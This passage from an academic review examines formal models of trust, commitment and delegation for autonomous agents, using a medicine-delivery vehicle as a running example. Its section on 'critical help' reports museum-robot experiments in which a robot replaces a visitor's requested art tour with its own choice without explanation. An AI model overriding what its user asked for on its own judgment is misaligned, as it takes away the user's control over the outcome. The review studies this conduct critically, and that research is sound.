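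*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* applies the idea of actual trust in a different formal language, Event-B. An Event-B model has variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are statements that must remain true after every event. Each event has guards, conditions that must hold before it can occur. Modellers start with a simple model and add detail in steps, called refinements, proving at each step that the new version conforms to the previous one. For example, they may add guards to an event but may not relax its existing restrictions. A program called Rodin generates the statements to be proved, known as proof obligations, and proves many of them automatically.

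Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*, extend this model to a fleet of delivery vehicles. They start with a dispatcher who assigns tasks to any vehicle within reach, without checking whether it is suitable. They then add three layers of trust:

- Strategic trust requires the vehicle to have the capabilities that the task needs.
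- Epistemic trust requires the dispatcher to know that the vehicle has them.
- Commitment trust requires the vehicle to be available and committed to the task.

A further refinement tracks whether each vehicle is available, ready, delivering or returning. It is meant to show that the trust conditions still hold as vehicles move between these states.

Altamimi and colleagues report 93 proof obligations, of which Rodin proved 90% automatically, but their table of results lists 131, with 117 (89%) proved automatically. The proofs show that the model is consistent with its own invariants. Altamimi and colleagues have not tested it on real deliveries, and they acknowledge that it assumes perfect communication and leaves out malicious agents.

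### The medicine case under the model's guards

Whether the vehicle gets the medicine depends on two events: the trust event, which records that the coordinator trusts the vehicle with the delivery, and the assign event, which gives it the job. The table lists the main guards for a vehicle that has enough range and a cooled compartment but lacks the rule about reporting cooling faults.

| Event | Guard | Does it hold for the vehicle? |
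|---|---|---|
| Trust | The model links this vehicle to this task | Yes, once the coordinator has picked it |
| Trust | The coordinator does not yet trust any vehicle | Yes, this is her first delivery |
| Trust | The coordinator knows the vehicle | Yes, she has its specifications |
| Trust | The vehicle has a confirmed commitment to the task | Yes, it has accepted the trip |
| Assign | The vehicle's capabilities overlap with the task's requirements | Yes, it has the range and the cooling |
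| Assign | Someone trusts the vehicle with this task | Yes, after the trust event |
| Assign | The task is unfinished and the vehicle is available | Yes |

None of the guards concerns the missing rule, so the vehicle gets the job and will drive on if the cooling fails.

The guard on knowledge uses a set of pairs, each consisting of a dispatcher and a vehicle that the dispatcher knows. In the 2023 model, the equivalent pair means the trustor is fully aware of the trustee's abilities. Altamimi and colleagues cite vehicles that are unaware of their own limitations as a reason for their work, and they conclude that the model represents a vehicle's awareness of its ability. But the article's invariants and guards contain no variable for that awareness or for the vehicle's knowledge of its responsibilities.

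Commitment is either true or false for each combination of coordinator, vehicle and task. The value is the same for a vehicle that has committed only to driving to the clinic as for one that has also committed to reporting faults. If the value is false, the coordinator cannot tell from it whether the vehicle broke its commitment or she released the vehicle from it.

The coordinator could try to solve the problem by adding fault reporting to the task's requirements. The delivery would then require enough range, a cooled compartment and fault reporting. This does not help under the printed guard, because the guard requires only that the two sets have at least one element in common:

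capabilities of the vehicle ∩ requirements of the task ≠ ∅

A vehicle with enough range but no cooling would satisfy the guard. Two of the invariants are stricter, since they require a task's minimum requirements to be a subset of the available capabilities. One of them pools the capabilities of the whole fleet, so it holds if one van has the cooling and another can report faults. The other requires that some vehicle known to the dispatcher, and linked to the task in the model, has everything the task needs. That need not be the vehicle that gets the job, and the printed invariant covers only tasks that the dispatcher has not yet defined. A better guard would require the chosen vehicle to have every capability the task needs, which would exclude the vehicle without fault reporting.

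Even the better guard would cover reporting only as an ability. If the vehicle had a working alarm but no instruction to use it on this trip, it would still count as capable in the model. To rule this out, the coordinator would have to list "has the reporting rule for this delivery" as a separate requirement, which she can do only if she has thought of it.

Two guards of the trust event also conflict. One requires that the coordinator does not yet appear in any recorded trust relation. The other requires a commitment attached to the trust relation the event is about to record, but an invariant allows commitments only for trust relations already on record. The two guards therefore cannot hold together, so no vehicle can become trusted and nobody can assign a task. Proofs that events preserve the invariants do not reveal this, because an event that never occurs cannot violate them. Stepping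 through the model with Rodin's animation tools would reveal it. The article prints only part of the model, so the conflict may have arisen when Altamimi and colleagues condensed it.

The definition of Akintunde and colleagues can handle the missing rule better, provided that the modeller includes the rule in the vehicle's local state. Suppose the task is to report a cooling fault, and the vehicle's protocol permits a report only if the rule is in its memory. A coordinator who has not checked the memory cannot tell whether the vehicle has the rule. If it doesn't, no permitted action would report a fault, so under this definition she cannot trust the vehicle with the task until she has checked. On the judgement view, she could estimate the probability that the vehicle has the rule and might reasonably go ahead without checking.

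### Trust as a condition for acting

Costantini and Pitoni use trust to regulate what an agent may do. In *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2026), they extend L-DINF, a logic for agents that have beliefs and limited resources and work in groups. An evaluator gives each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high. A policy authority, which may be a different group, sets the levels that each action requires. An agent counts as able to perform an action if it can technically execute the action, its role allows it, and its trust level is high enough.

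Under the policy, an agent may take a critical action alone if its trust level reaches the autonomy threshold. If its trust level is at or below the blocking threshold, it is not allowed to act. If its trust level is between the two thresholds, it must delegate the action.

Costantini and Pitoni give the example of a junior security analyst who wants to isolate a compromised computer. His medium trust level is above the low blocking threshold but below the very high autonomy threshold, so he must delegate. A senior responder with a very high trust level may act alone, and her group lends her to the analyst's group for the job. She prefers to restrict the computer's network access, which serves the same purpose with less disruption. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold to medium, the analyst could no longer even delegate, although his skills would be the same.

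L-DINF has an advantage over the Event-B model because it separates what an agent can do from what its role permits. A modeller could state that the delivery vehicle can open its compartment for anyone but is permitted to open it only for clinic staff. However, Costantini and Pitoni assume that an agent's permissions are the same in all the situations it considers possible. Every agent in the logic therefore knows its own permissions, and a modeller cannot represent a vehicle that is unaware of a limit on its authority.

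Intentions have a similar limitation. In the extended logic, an agent intends an action whenever it can execute the action and has a high enough trust level. A vehicle that can drive to the clinic or stay in the yard, and has enough trust for both, would therefore intend both. This rule helps decide which intentions to permit, but it does not show what the vehicle has committed to do.

Costantini and Pitoni take the trust levels from outside the logic so that designers can combine it with any method of assessing trust. The same rules would apply whether an evaluator verified the trustee's present state or used its reputation.

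### The gain over reputation and the cost of a model

A check can quickly settle a question that a trustee's record may leave open for a long time. In the earlier calculation, a hundred trips could barely separate a vehicle with the reporting rule from one without it. If the coordinator can read the vehicle's configuration, she can tell whether it has the rule without observing any trips. She can also check a new vehicle with no record, or an old one about to do an unfamiliar job. *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (2024), a shorter paper by Akintunde and colleagues, adds that a check suits changing conditions better than trust relations that designers fix in advance.

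To make the check, however, she needs a model that includes everything relevant and access to the vehicle's internal state, which its owner may refuse. The 2023 Event-B paper warns that full access to agents' intentions would conflict with privacy and with the engineering practice of keeping the inner workings of components separate, so it uses publicly announced commitments instead.

An announcement can be false, though. Akintunde and colleagues criticise models based on mental states because finding out an agent's true intentions remains an open problem. Their own definition avoids the problem only by assuming that agents declare their intentions publicly and never change them. If the vehicle's operator announces a commitment and then gives priority to a better-paid delivery, the coordinator will lose the medicine even though she verified the announcement. A record of how often the operator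 has kept its commitments would help her. Akintunde and colleagues accept that an agent can use both kinds of trust. This seems the right policy for the coordinator, who can check whatever is open to inspection and use the record for the rest.

Checking whether a group has a suitable strategy can also be computationally hard. When agents have incomplete information and no memory of earlier states, a program can always determine the answer, but no known method is efficient for all large models. If they remember earlier states, the problem is undecidable in general. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* identifies a decidable case in which agents have memory and their actions use up a resource.

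Systems that learn their behaviour from data are even harder to check. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) argues that formal verification works well for closed systems with stable specifications but poorly where systems and people's trust in them keep changing. She co-wrote both Event-B models and now thinks tools such as Event-B need to be extended to cover how trust changes with evidence. She also notes that methods for verifying neural networks still do not scale well. She proposes proving a system's high-level properties and monitoring its learned components while it runs.

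Akintunde and colleagues suggest applying their definition to systems in which a neural network handles perception and a controller with explicit rules chooses the actions. The coordinator could look up the reporting rule in such a controller. If the vehicle had instead learned from examples when to send a report, she might find no single rule to inspect and would have to test how the vehicle behaves when the cooling fails.

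## Delegation as an agreement the trustee must know and accept

The coordinator inspects the vehicle's configuration without the vehicle's participation. Defenders of the agreement view think that delegation takes two parties, one who proposes the task with its duties and limits and one who accepts or declines it. On this view, the coordinator has not given the vehicle a duty to report cooling faults until the vehicle accepts it.

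### The complaint that theories of trust leave out the trustee

Chandrasekharan (2002), in a technical report on cognitive science for Carleton University, objected that the leading formal models of trust between software agents treat the trustee as passive. One of his targets was a model that Stephen Marsh published in 1994. Marsh calculated the trust of agent x in agent y, in situation α, as a product:

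trust of x in y in α = utility of α to x × importance of α to x × x's general trust in y

Agent x cooperates if the result is above a threshold, which x works out from the risk and competence it perceives. Agent x estimates every quantity, and the trustee is passive. Chandrasekharan argued that real trustees are never passive, because they send signals, answer questions and try to make others trust them more.

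He gave the example of a taxi driver who has always driven a passenger safely. One evening the passenger sees him come out of a bar. The driver shows no sign of being drunk and still meets every criterion in the model, but the passenger would probably not get in. The driver may only have gone in to see a friend. A short conversation could settle the matter, but Marsh's model does not allow for one.

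Chandrasekharan made the same complaint about Castelfranchi's list of beliefs, which describes what the trustor thinks about the trustee's mind but not how the trustor comes to think it. Taddeo similarly objected that earlier definitions cover only the trustor's beliefs, but for different reasons. She wanted a theory that would also explain how trust affects the behaviour of both agents and what part it plays in the growth of social systems.

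The complaint fairly describes how these writers define trust, but it is less fair to Castelfranchi's theory of delegation, in which strict delegation requires the trustee's acceptance. Chandrasekharan himself cites Castelfranchi's remark that delegating a task creates a social relation that binds the two agents.

Neither critic requires the trustee to know its duties. In Taddeo's own definition, the trustee contributes a record of past performance, which it can have without knowing that anyone relies on it. Chandrasekharan proposes designing trustworthy agents and communicating their design to others through reliable signals. His model is the peacock's tail, which reliably indicates health because a sick bird lacks the resources to grow one. The peacock does not need to know what its tail indicates. Similarly, a signal could inform the coordinator about the vehicle's cooling unit without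 informing the vehicle of its responsibilities.

### Commitments and Singh's logic of trust

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact, use the idea of a social commitment to give the trustee a larger role. In a commitment, a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring about an outcome if a condition holds. For example, a merchant (the debtor) may be committed to delivering goods to a customer (the creditor) if the customer pays.

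The debtor creates a commitment, for instance by accepting a request, and discharges it by bringing about the outcome. The debtor may also cancel the commitment, or the creditor may release the debtor from it. If the condition holds and the debtor neither produces the outcome nor obtains a release, the debtor has broken the commitment. Both parties can track these changes from the messages and events between them, without knowing each other's intentions.

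Singh (2011) gives trust the same four-part structure in *Trust as Dependence*. He writes T_xy(r, u) for "x trusts y to bring about u if r holds" and C_yx(r, u) for "y is committed to x to bring about u if r holds". In the merchant's case, the customer's trust is T(pay, deliver) and the merchant's commitment is C(pay, deliver). Neither definition includes the other, so a customer can trust a merchant who has committed to nothing, and a merchant can be committed even if the customer distrusts him.

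Singh then lists 21 postulates, which are rules a designer may adopt for reasoning about trust. Most concern the logical form of the trust relation. The table gives seven of the 21, where R means "on the course of events that actually happens" and U means "until".

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning | What it requires of the trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | u → ¬T_xy(r, u) | Once the outcome holds, the trust is no longer active | Nothing |
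| Activation | T_xy(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → T_xy(s, u) | When part of the condition holds, the trust depends only on the rest | Nothing |
| Persistence | T_xy(r, u) → T_xy(r, u) U (u ∨ r) | Trust lasts at least until the condition or the outcome holds | Nothing |
| Exposure | C_xy(r, u) → T_yx(r, u) | The creditor trusts the debtor to keep the commitment | Nothing beyond the commitment it already has |
| Transient alignment | T_xy(r, u) → C_yx(r, u) | The trustee has a commitment that matches the trust | A commitment |
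| Well-placed trust | T_xy(true, u) → Ru | The outcome comes about, perhaps by luck | Success |
| Whole-hearted alignment | T_xy(s, v) → R(s → (C_yx(s, v) U v)) | Once the condition holds, the trustee stays committed until the outcome comes about | A lasting commitment |

As printed, two of these postulates conflict. Suppose the coordinator unconditionally trusts the vehicle to deliver the medicine. The well-placed trust postulate requires that the vehicle has already delivered it, but under the completion postulate her trust ends as soon as it has. The conflict disappears if well-placed trust requires only that the vehicle eventually deliver the medicine, and Singh's language has an operator for "eventually".

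The two alignment postulates matter most for the medicine case. Suppose the coordinator trusts the vehicle to report a cooling fault, T(fault, report), although the vehicle has not committed to doing so. The basic logic allows this, and if the cooling fails and no report comes, her trust was misplaced. Singh points out that nobody can then fault the trustee for non-compliance, because it may never have committed itself. If a designer adopts transient alignment, the same situation violates a rule of the system, and the designer can check for it before the vehicle leaves.

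Singh uses a car insurance claim to show how to apply the logic. After an accident, a driver has to choose a garage, while the insurer, a call centre and a firm of assessors handle his claim. Singh advises the system's designers to first work out which party has to trust which, then introduce commitments that support this trust. The driver would not trust just any mechanic, but he has more reason to trust an approved one if the insurer is committed to getting the car repaired. A hospital could similarly require a commitment from the company that operates the vehicle.

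Singh's logic therefore only partly answers the complaint of neglect. It has no operator for knowledge, so a modeller can record that the vehicle is committed to reporting faults even if the vehicle has no information about that duty. To rule this out, the modeller has to specify that a commitment begins only when the debtor has received and accepted its terms.

### Promises about one's own behaviour

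Promise theory starts from the rule that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself" (Burgess, 2026). Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 to describe CFEngine, a program that lets the computers in a data centre maintain themselves according to a policy. Earlier researchers had tried to model such systems with logics of obligation, in which one agent determines what another must do. Burgess argues in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) that this approach failed because an autonomous agent may not receive an instruction or may have no reason to follow it.

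A promise here is an intention that an agent has shared with another. Cooperation takes two promises. One agent promises some behaviour, written +b, and the other promises to accept it, written −b. If the offer and the acceptance differ, only their overlap takes effect. An imposition is an attempt to make another agent accept something without its agreement. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. The thrower cannot tell whether the other person has noticed the ball or has any reason to catch it.

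Suppose the coordinator instructs the vehicle to drive to the clinic, arrive by three, keep the box cold, and report any cooling fault. If the vehicle's software accepts only the first three kinds of instruction, the overlap between what was instructed and what was accepted leaves out the duty to report. The coordinator has tried to impose that duty, but the vehicle has not promised to fulfil it.

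A promise to report a fault is also conditional. Burgess adds that an agent promising b if c happens must accept information about c from whichever agent supplies it, and must let the other party know that it does. The vehicle's promise is therefore complete only if the vehicle takes readings from the temperature sensor and the coordinator knows this. A vehicle with a reporting rule but no connection to the sensor could not make the full promise.

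Employees often have to follow orders. In Longin and Nguyen's example, a company president creates an obligation that an employee cannot refuse. Promise theorists can explain this obligation by an earlier promise. One of Burgess's examples is an agent that promises to follow another agent's orders, and the employee made this kind of promise when she took the job. The same explanation applies to a vehicle if its operator has configured it to accept any instruction from the hospital. But this general promise does not guarantee that the vehicle will receive a particular order or be able to interpret it.

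Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust as an agent's expectation that another agent will keep a promise. They express it as a probability between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each kind of promise. If the coordinator assigns 0.95 to the vehicle's promise to arrive on time and 0.3 to its promise to report faults, she can see that fault reporting needs attention, which a single value for the vehicle would not show.

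This definition requires less of the trustee than it first seems to. According to Bergstra and Burgess, the truster must have heard of the promise or be able to infer it, and she can also estimate how reliably an agent would keep a promise it has not yet made. She may therefore infer a promise from the vehicle's appearance or advertising even when its software contains no such promise. Burgess also uses "promise" broadly enough to say that a door handle promises to open a door, though a door handle does not know its responsibilities.

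Burgess also places the responsibility for a broken promise mainly on the party that relied on it. Under what he calls the downstream principle, the agent that receives a promise makes the final decision whether to use it, so that agent should have arranged a second supplier or planned for failure. If the medicine spoils, the coordinator can blame only her own policy. Burgess separates this causal responsibility from moral culpability, which he leaves to norms and the law.

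The principle is sound advice for planning, because the coordinator cannot rule out failure by getting a promise. It is less convincing as an account of who should be held responsible for the loss. Burgess accepts that an agent with no alternative supplier has given up its independence, and a small hospital may well have access to only one vehicle. If the vehicle's operator promised to report faults and did not, the hospital could reasonably blame the operator even if the hospital had no backup.

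Promise theory is more useful for finding promises that nobody has made. Burgess works through a case in which a server delivers something to a client through an intermediary. In the medicine example, the hospital is the server, the vehicle is the intermediary and the clinic is the client. The pattern requires these promises:

- The hospital promises the clinic a usable dose, on condition that the vehicle delivers it.
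- The hospital promises the vehicle that it will hand over the box and use the vehicle's service.
- The vehicle promises the hospital that it will take the box and deliver it.
- The vehicle promises the clinic that it will deliver what it has received from the hospital.
- The clinic promises both the hospital and the vehicle that it will accept the delivery.

This list does not include a promise to report a cooling fault, so the designer would have to add one from the vehicle to the hospital. Burgess notes that the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Many people therefore leave some promises out and trust the other parties instead.

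### What passes to the trustee and what stays with the trustor

A promise or commitment records what the trustee has agreed to do, but it does not determine what happens to the trustor's responsibility. The computer scientists Timothy Norman and Chris Reed have developed logics to address this question.

In *Delegation and Responsibility*, Norman and Reed (2000) observe that one agent can delegate a task to another by issuing one or more imperatives. They specify the meaning of imperatives in a language that covers both actions and states, so one agent can tell another either to do something or to achieve a result.

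Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition of a task also distinguishes the action from the goal. If the coordinator delegates only the action, "drive this box to the clinic", the vehicle fulfils the order even if the medicine is spoiled. If she delegates the goal, "get a usable dose to the clinic by three", delivering spoiled medicine is a failure. The vehicle may then choose its own route, but it needs to know more, including what makes a dose usable and how far it may depart from the usual procedure.

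The coordinator has to delegate the duty to report separately, whether she delegates an action or a goal. Even if she delegates a goal, the vehicle can no longer achieve it once the cooling has failed and the dose is spoiled, and the order does not cover what to do next.

Norman and Reed also distinguish whole-hearted satisfaction of an imperative from merely extensional satisfaction, in which the ordered result simply comes about. For example, the cooling unit might fail on a freezing day and the medicine stay cold only because of the weather. A coordinator who looks only at results cannot tell this from whole-hearted satisfaction. Singh's postulates contain a similar contrast between well-placed trust, which luck can satisfy, and whole-hearted alignment, which requires a lasting commitment.

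A later paper, *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2010), extends a logic of action and time to describe how agents acquire, transfer and discharge responsibility. An agent that delegates a task may keep some responsibility for it. When the coordinator sends the vehicle, the vehicle becomes responsible for the trip, but the hospital still owes the clinic a dose. The coordinator remains responsible for choosing a suitable vehicle, giving it the rules it needs and sending a replacement if it reports a fault. If she never gave it the reporting rule, she is partly responsible for the failure.

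Guelev (2014), in *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL*, models how an agent can divide its powers among several sub-agents, and contrasts this with Norman and Reed's work on responsibilities. In one example, an agent transfers its ability to unlock something to a key. Whoever holds the key can unlock it, and the original agent cannot unlock it without the key. Similarly, the coordinator could give away the only code and lose the ability to open the compartment, but remain responsible for what happens to the medicine.

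Delegating to a group makes it harder to determine who has which duty. Norman and Reed apply their logic to communication with groups, and Singh has postulates for trust in teams. Under one of these postulates, a coordinator who trusts the vehicle to report faults also trusts any team that includes the vehicle to do so. If the designer also adopts transient alignment, the team of the vehicle and a porter is committed to reporting. This does not imply that the porter himself is committed, and he may never have heard of the duty. If both receive the order "one of you must report a fault", each may leave it to the other. An agreement with a group therefore needs to specify each member's part, and each member has to accept its own.

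### The medicine delivery as an accepted commitment

The coordinator could write the delivery as two commitments, with V for the vehicle and H for the hospital:

- C_VH(loaded, usable dose at the clinic by three)
- C_VH(cooling fault, immediate report to the coordinator)

If the cooling fails and spoils the dose, the vehicle can no longer keep the first commitment, and the second then becomes active. A single commitment to deliver is therefore not enough. In the delivery model of Altamimi and colleagues, a commitment was either true or false for the whole task, whereas here the coordinator can see its content and follow what happens to it.

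For a machine, accepting the second commitment should mean more than returning a message. Its software should check that it can interpret the duty, that it receives the temperature readings and that it can reach the coordinator. It should then add the rule to those it uses on this trip and send a confirmation. The state of the commitment helps the coordinator interpret what happens later:

| What happens | State of the commitment to report | What the coordinator can conclude |
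|---|---|---|
| The vehicle accepts, and reports the fault when it occurs | Discharged | It kept the commitment |
| The vehicle accepts, but drives on after the fault | Broken | The operator has a failure to explain |
| The vehicle accepts, then withdraws because its radio has failed | Cancelled | She needs another vehicle or another way to monitor the box |
| She tells the vehicle that the box holds a dummy load and needs no report | Released | The vehicle owes her no report |
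| The vehicle never received or accepted the duty | Never created | Her trust was misplaced, and the handover was at fault |

Without a record of acceptance, she cannot tell the second case from the last, because in both the vehicle delivers spoiled medicine and sends no warning. But in the second case she should ask the operator to find the fault, while in the last she should change how she hands over tasks.

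Acceptance also helps before the trip. A vehicle that declines the duty because it lacks a reporting rule has told the coordinator what is wrong, and she can supply the rule instead of hiring a different vehicle. The value of a confirmation depends on how selectively vehicles give it. In the earlier calculation, she should delegate only if she is at least 75% sure that the vehicle has the rule. Suppose she starts at 50%, that every vehicle with the rule accepts the duty, and that a fraction a of those without it accept as well. After an acceptance, her probability that the vehicle has the rule is

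0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5a) = 1 / (1 + a)

If only a fifth of the vehicles without the rule accept, the probability rises to 83%, and delegating is worth about 1.8. If half of them accept, the probability rises only to 67%, and delegating is worth about −1.6, so she should keep the task. The break-even value of a is about one third. If every vehicle confirms every instruction automatically, a is 1 and the confirmation gives her no information. Chandrasekharan's point about reliable signals applies here, because an acceptance is useful only if it is hard for a vehicle without the rule to give.

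People keep agreements partly because they dislike prison and shame, but Chandrasekharan also notes that such threats would not work on a robot. Making a promise may strengthen a person's motive to keep it, which experiments could test, but there is no reason to assume the same of a delivery vehicle. The vehicle's acceptance is useful because it records information and activates a rule. For anything like a penalty, the hospital has to turn to the operator. Chandrasekharan likewise holds people ultimately accountable for what an agent does.

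An agreement also covers only the duties someone puts into it. If the coordinator forgets the reporting rule, the vehicle can accept everything she proposes without taking on the duty to report. It would help if the hospital attached the rule to every delivery of medicine as a standard term, so that the coordinator didn't have to remember it each time.

### People who are trusted without knowing it

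An obvious objection to the agreement view is that people often trust others who have agreed to nothing. Bergstra and Burgess mention a jeweller who trusts passers-by not to smash the shop window, though they have promised her nothing and most never think about her. Castelfranchi's weak delegation also requires nothing of the other party. If these are cases of genuine trust, then trust cannot require the trustee's acceptance.

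The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for the philosopher Katherine Hawley, trust differs from mere reliance because the trustee has a commitment, not because of goodwill or any other motive. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you count on eating what is left. You rely on him, but you do not trust him to feed you, because he has never committed to doing so. If he eats everything one day, you may go hungry, but he has not let you down. Lewendon-Evans's review of Hawley's 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, describes how she also uses commitment to explain distrust, betrayal and non-reliance.

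On this account, a trustee can have the relevant commitment without knowing who relies on it. A pharmacist who has undertaken to check every prescription is committed to patients she will never meet. She knows her responsibilities but may not know that a particular patient is trusting her today. The objection therefore counts against requiring the trustee to know of each person's trust, but not against requiring it to know its duties. Likewise, the delivery vehicle needs the reporting rule but needs no information about the coordinator's attitude to the vehicle.

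Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, argues against Hawley's account of both trust and distrust, but also proposes a way to repair it. Close friendship is another difficult case for her account. Chandrasekharan calls a person's trust in an old friend across an unlimited range of situations "open trust". Nobody has listed the friend's responsibilities, and the friend may not know what they are. A defender of Hawley could answer that friendship itself involves a broad commitment, but the broader the commitment, the harder it is for either friend to work out what it requires in a particular case.

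The jeweller's case is easier for the agreement view to explain, since passers-by have a general duty not to break windows even if they have promised nothing. A defender could call her attitude reliance on that duty, or could accept that it is trust and require acceptance only for delegation. The second answer is better because trust is an attitude, which the jeweller can have without anyone's consent. Delegating a task with new duties is an act meant to change what the other party does, and it can fail if that party never learns of those duties. For example, the coordinator can trust a vehicle that has accepted nothing, but she cannot count on it to follow a reporting rule it does not have.

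## How a trustee should interpret, question or decline a task

A trustee that has accepted a task still has to work out what the trustor wants. Suppose the coordinator tells the vehicle to take the medicine to the clinic by the ring road, and an accident closes that road. The vehicle could wait, take another road, turn back or call her. The best choice depends on why she named the ring road. She may have picked it because it is usually the fastest, or because she knows the side streets are too rough for glass vials.

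### Adoption and the levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the trustee's side of delegation "adoption". A trustee adopts a delegator's goal when it has the goal because the delegator has it, and only for as long as the delegator has it. If the clinic sends its patient home and the coordinator no longer needs a dose there, a vehicle that has adopted her goal has no reason to finish the trip, but one that only follows a route will drive on.

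A trustee that adopts a task can follow the request more or less closely. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) lists seven levels of help. In the medicine case, the requested action is to drive via the ring road, and the requested result is a usable dose at the clinic by three.

| Level | What the vehicle does | What it must know to choose this |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Takes the ring road and delivers a usable dose by three | The instruction and its own abilities |
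| Sub help | Runs low on power and leaves the box in a refrigerator at a depot on the ring road | Which partial result is still of use to her |
| Critical sub help | Takes another road and gets only as far as a depot there | The same, and whether the route matters |
| Over help | Delivers as asked and brings back the empty boxes she had planned to collect | The larger plan that the delivery belongs to |
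| Critical help | Takes another road and still delivers a usable dose by three | Why she named the ring road, and what else depends on it |
| Critical over help | Takes another road, delivers the dose and brings back the boxes | Both the reason for the route and the larger plan |
| Hyper-critical help | Learns that the patient is now at the hospital and takes the medicine back there | Interests of hers that she did not consider when she gave the order |

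The vehicle's warning about a cooling fault is literal help if the coordinator made reporting part of the task. Otherwise, the vehicle is acting on its own initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this spontaneous help, but the coordinator cannot plan on it.

They also point out that someone has to check whether the task has succeeded. The trustor can keep this job, pass it to the trustee or a third party, or drop it, but the parties often don't say which they have chosen. The coordinator may assume that the vehicle is monitoring the temperature, while its software only stores the readings for her to check.

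The vehicle can tell from how she specifies the task how much it may decide. In closed delegation she specifies every action, and in open delegation she leaves some of the planning to the vehicle. She can rarely avoid open delegation altogether, because the vehicle has information about the roads that she lacks. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) note that as robots gain autonomy, people can tell them what to do rather than how, which can lead to unexpected behaviour. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept as a trade-off that the better an agent can plan for itself, the more likely it is to produce something other than what the trustor had in mind.

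### A museum robot that changes the request

In *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, Cantucci and Falcone (2022) tested literal and critical help on 26 people. A small humanoid robot, Nao, asked each person for a favourite period of art and then chose a tour of a virtual museum. If the museum's curators rated that period as highly relevant, the robot gave literal help by showing it. Otherwise it gave critical help by looking for a more relevant period, preferably a similar one. It gave no reason for the change.

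The 11 people who received literal help rated their satisfaction with the recommendation at 4.36 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 15 who received critical help rated it at 3.00. One admirer of Impressionism got a tour of Surrealism and gave it a 4, while another got Expressionism and gave it a 1. Cantucci and Falcone report that 73.3% of the critical-help group judged the tour positively, but this figure includes four people who chose the midpoint. Only seven of the 15 rated it above the midpoint, and four gave it the lowest mark. The comparison is also weakened because the robot did not assign the kinds of help at random. People got critical help because of the period they liked, so the groups differed in taste from the start.

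The experiment in *Redefining User Expectations* avoids this problem. In an exhibition centre in Rome, 84 visitors each took a literal and a critical virtual tour, in varying order. The literal tour showed the most important works of the visitor's favourite period. The critical tour could include important works from other periods, and took into account crowding in the simulated rooms and the visitor's tolerance for crowds. In the table of means, satisfaction with the tour rose from 3.17 with literal help to 3.52 with critical help, while satisfaction with the robot's choice, given the visitor's stated tastes, fell from 3.82 to 3.48.

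People may therefore like a result and still object to how a robot arrived at it. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. The tour ratings improved only among visitors who received critical help first, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that the order made no difference. Visitors also had to compare the robot's choice with their stated tastes when rating it, so a robot that departed from those tastes was almost bound to score lower. And visitors may have preferred the critical tour because its rooms were quieter. That would still favour critical help, since the robot used information about the visitor that it ignored in the literal tour, but it would not show that people are happy to have their choice of art overruled.

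### Working out that someone is relying on the trustee

Before it departs from an order, a trustee should have some idea of what the trustor stands to lose. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, propose a way for a robot to work this out. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act so as to reduce a risk that the trustor has taken. They represent the situation in an outcome matrix, a table from game theory with one party's actions in the rows and the other's in the columns. With the payoffs from the earlier calculation, the coordinator's matrix looks like this:

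| | The vehicle gets a usable dose to the clinic | The vehicle does not |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the vehicle | 100 | −200 |
| She keeps the task | 0 | 0 |

Wagner and colleagues set four conditions for trust:

- If she takes the trusting action, her outcome depends on the trustee. Here the difference is 300, and it must exceed a small threshold.
- If she does not take it, the trustee's behaviour makes little or no difference to her. Here she gets 0 either way.
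- She does best if the trustee maintains her trust, worse if she never trusts it, and worst if it violates her trust. Here 100 > 0 > −200.
- She believes that the trustee is likely enough to maintain her trust.

A robot that has the matrix can check the first three conditions by arithmetic. If the schedule wrongly lists the trip as a test run with a dummy load, every entry in the vehicle's matrix is 0, so the vehicle finds no trust and gives way to other deliveries. The fourth condition is harder because it concerns the coordinator's state of mind. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may see trust where the trustor felt she had no other option.

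In a test of the conditions, 128 people read short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out of a building, and judged whether the main character's decision showed trust. People agreed that a story involved trust in 93% of 640 responses when it met the conditions, but agreed that it did not in only 66% of 896 responses when it violated them. A robot using these conditions would therefore miss many cases that people regard as trust. The test shows that people roughly share the definition, but the stories stated every payoff, and a robot would have to work out the payoffs for itself.

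Another set of experiments shows how easily a robot could misread behaviour. People navigated a simulated maze on a computer and could choose to follow a guide robot. In one version, they earned a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, many said they trusted it less but followed it again in the next round because they thought a poor guide was better than none. A robot that judged trust by counting followers would have overestimated it. In another version, the maze was a building in an emergency, and people's characters would survive only if they got out in time. One failure then reduced the number of followers by 50%, compared with 30% in the bonus version, and people's choices matched their reported trust much more closely.

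### Correcting what the trustor expects

Wagner and colleagues also want robots to recognise when people trust them too much. They surveyed parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with impaired mobility, and most parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in the device. A robot that detects such expectations should discourage people from taking the risk.

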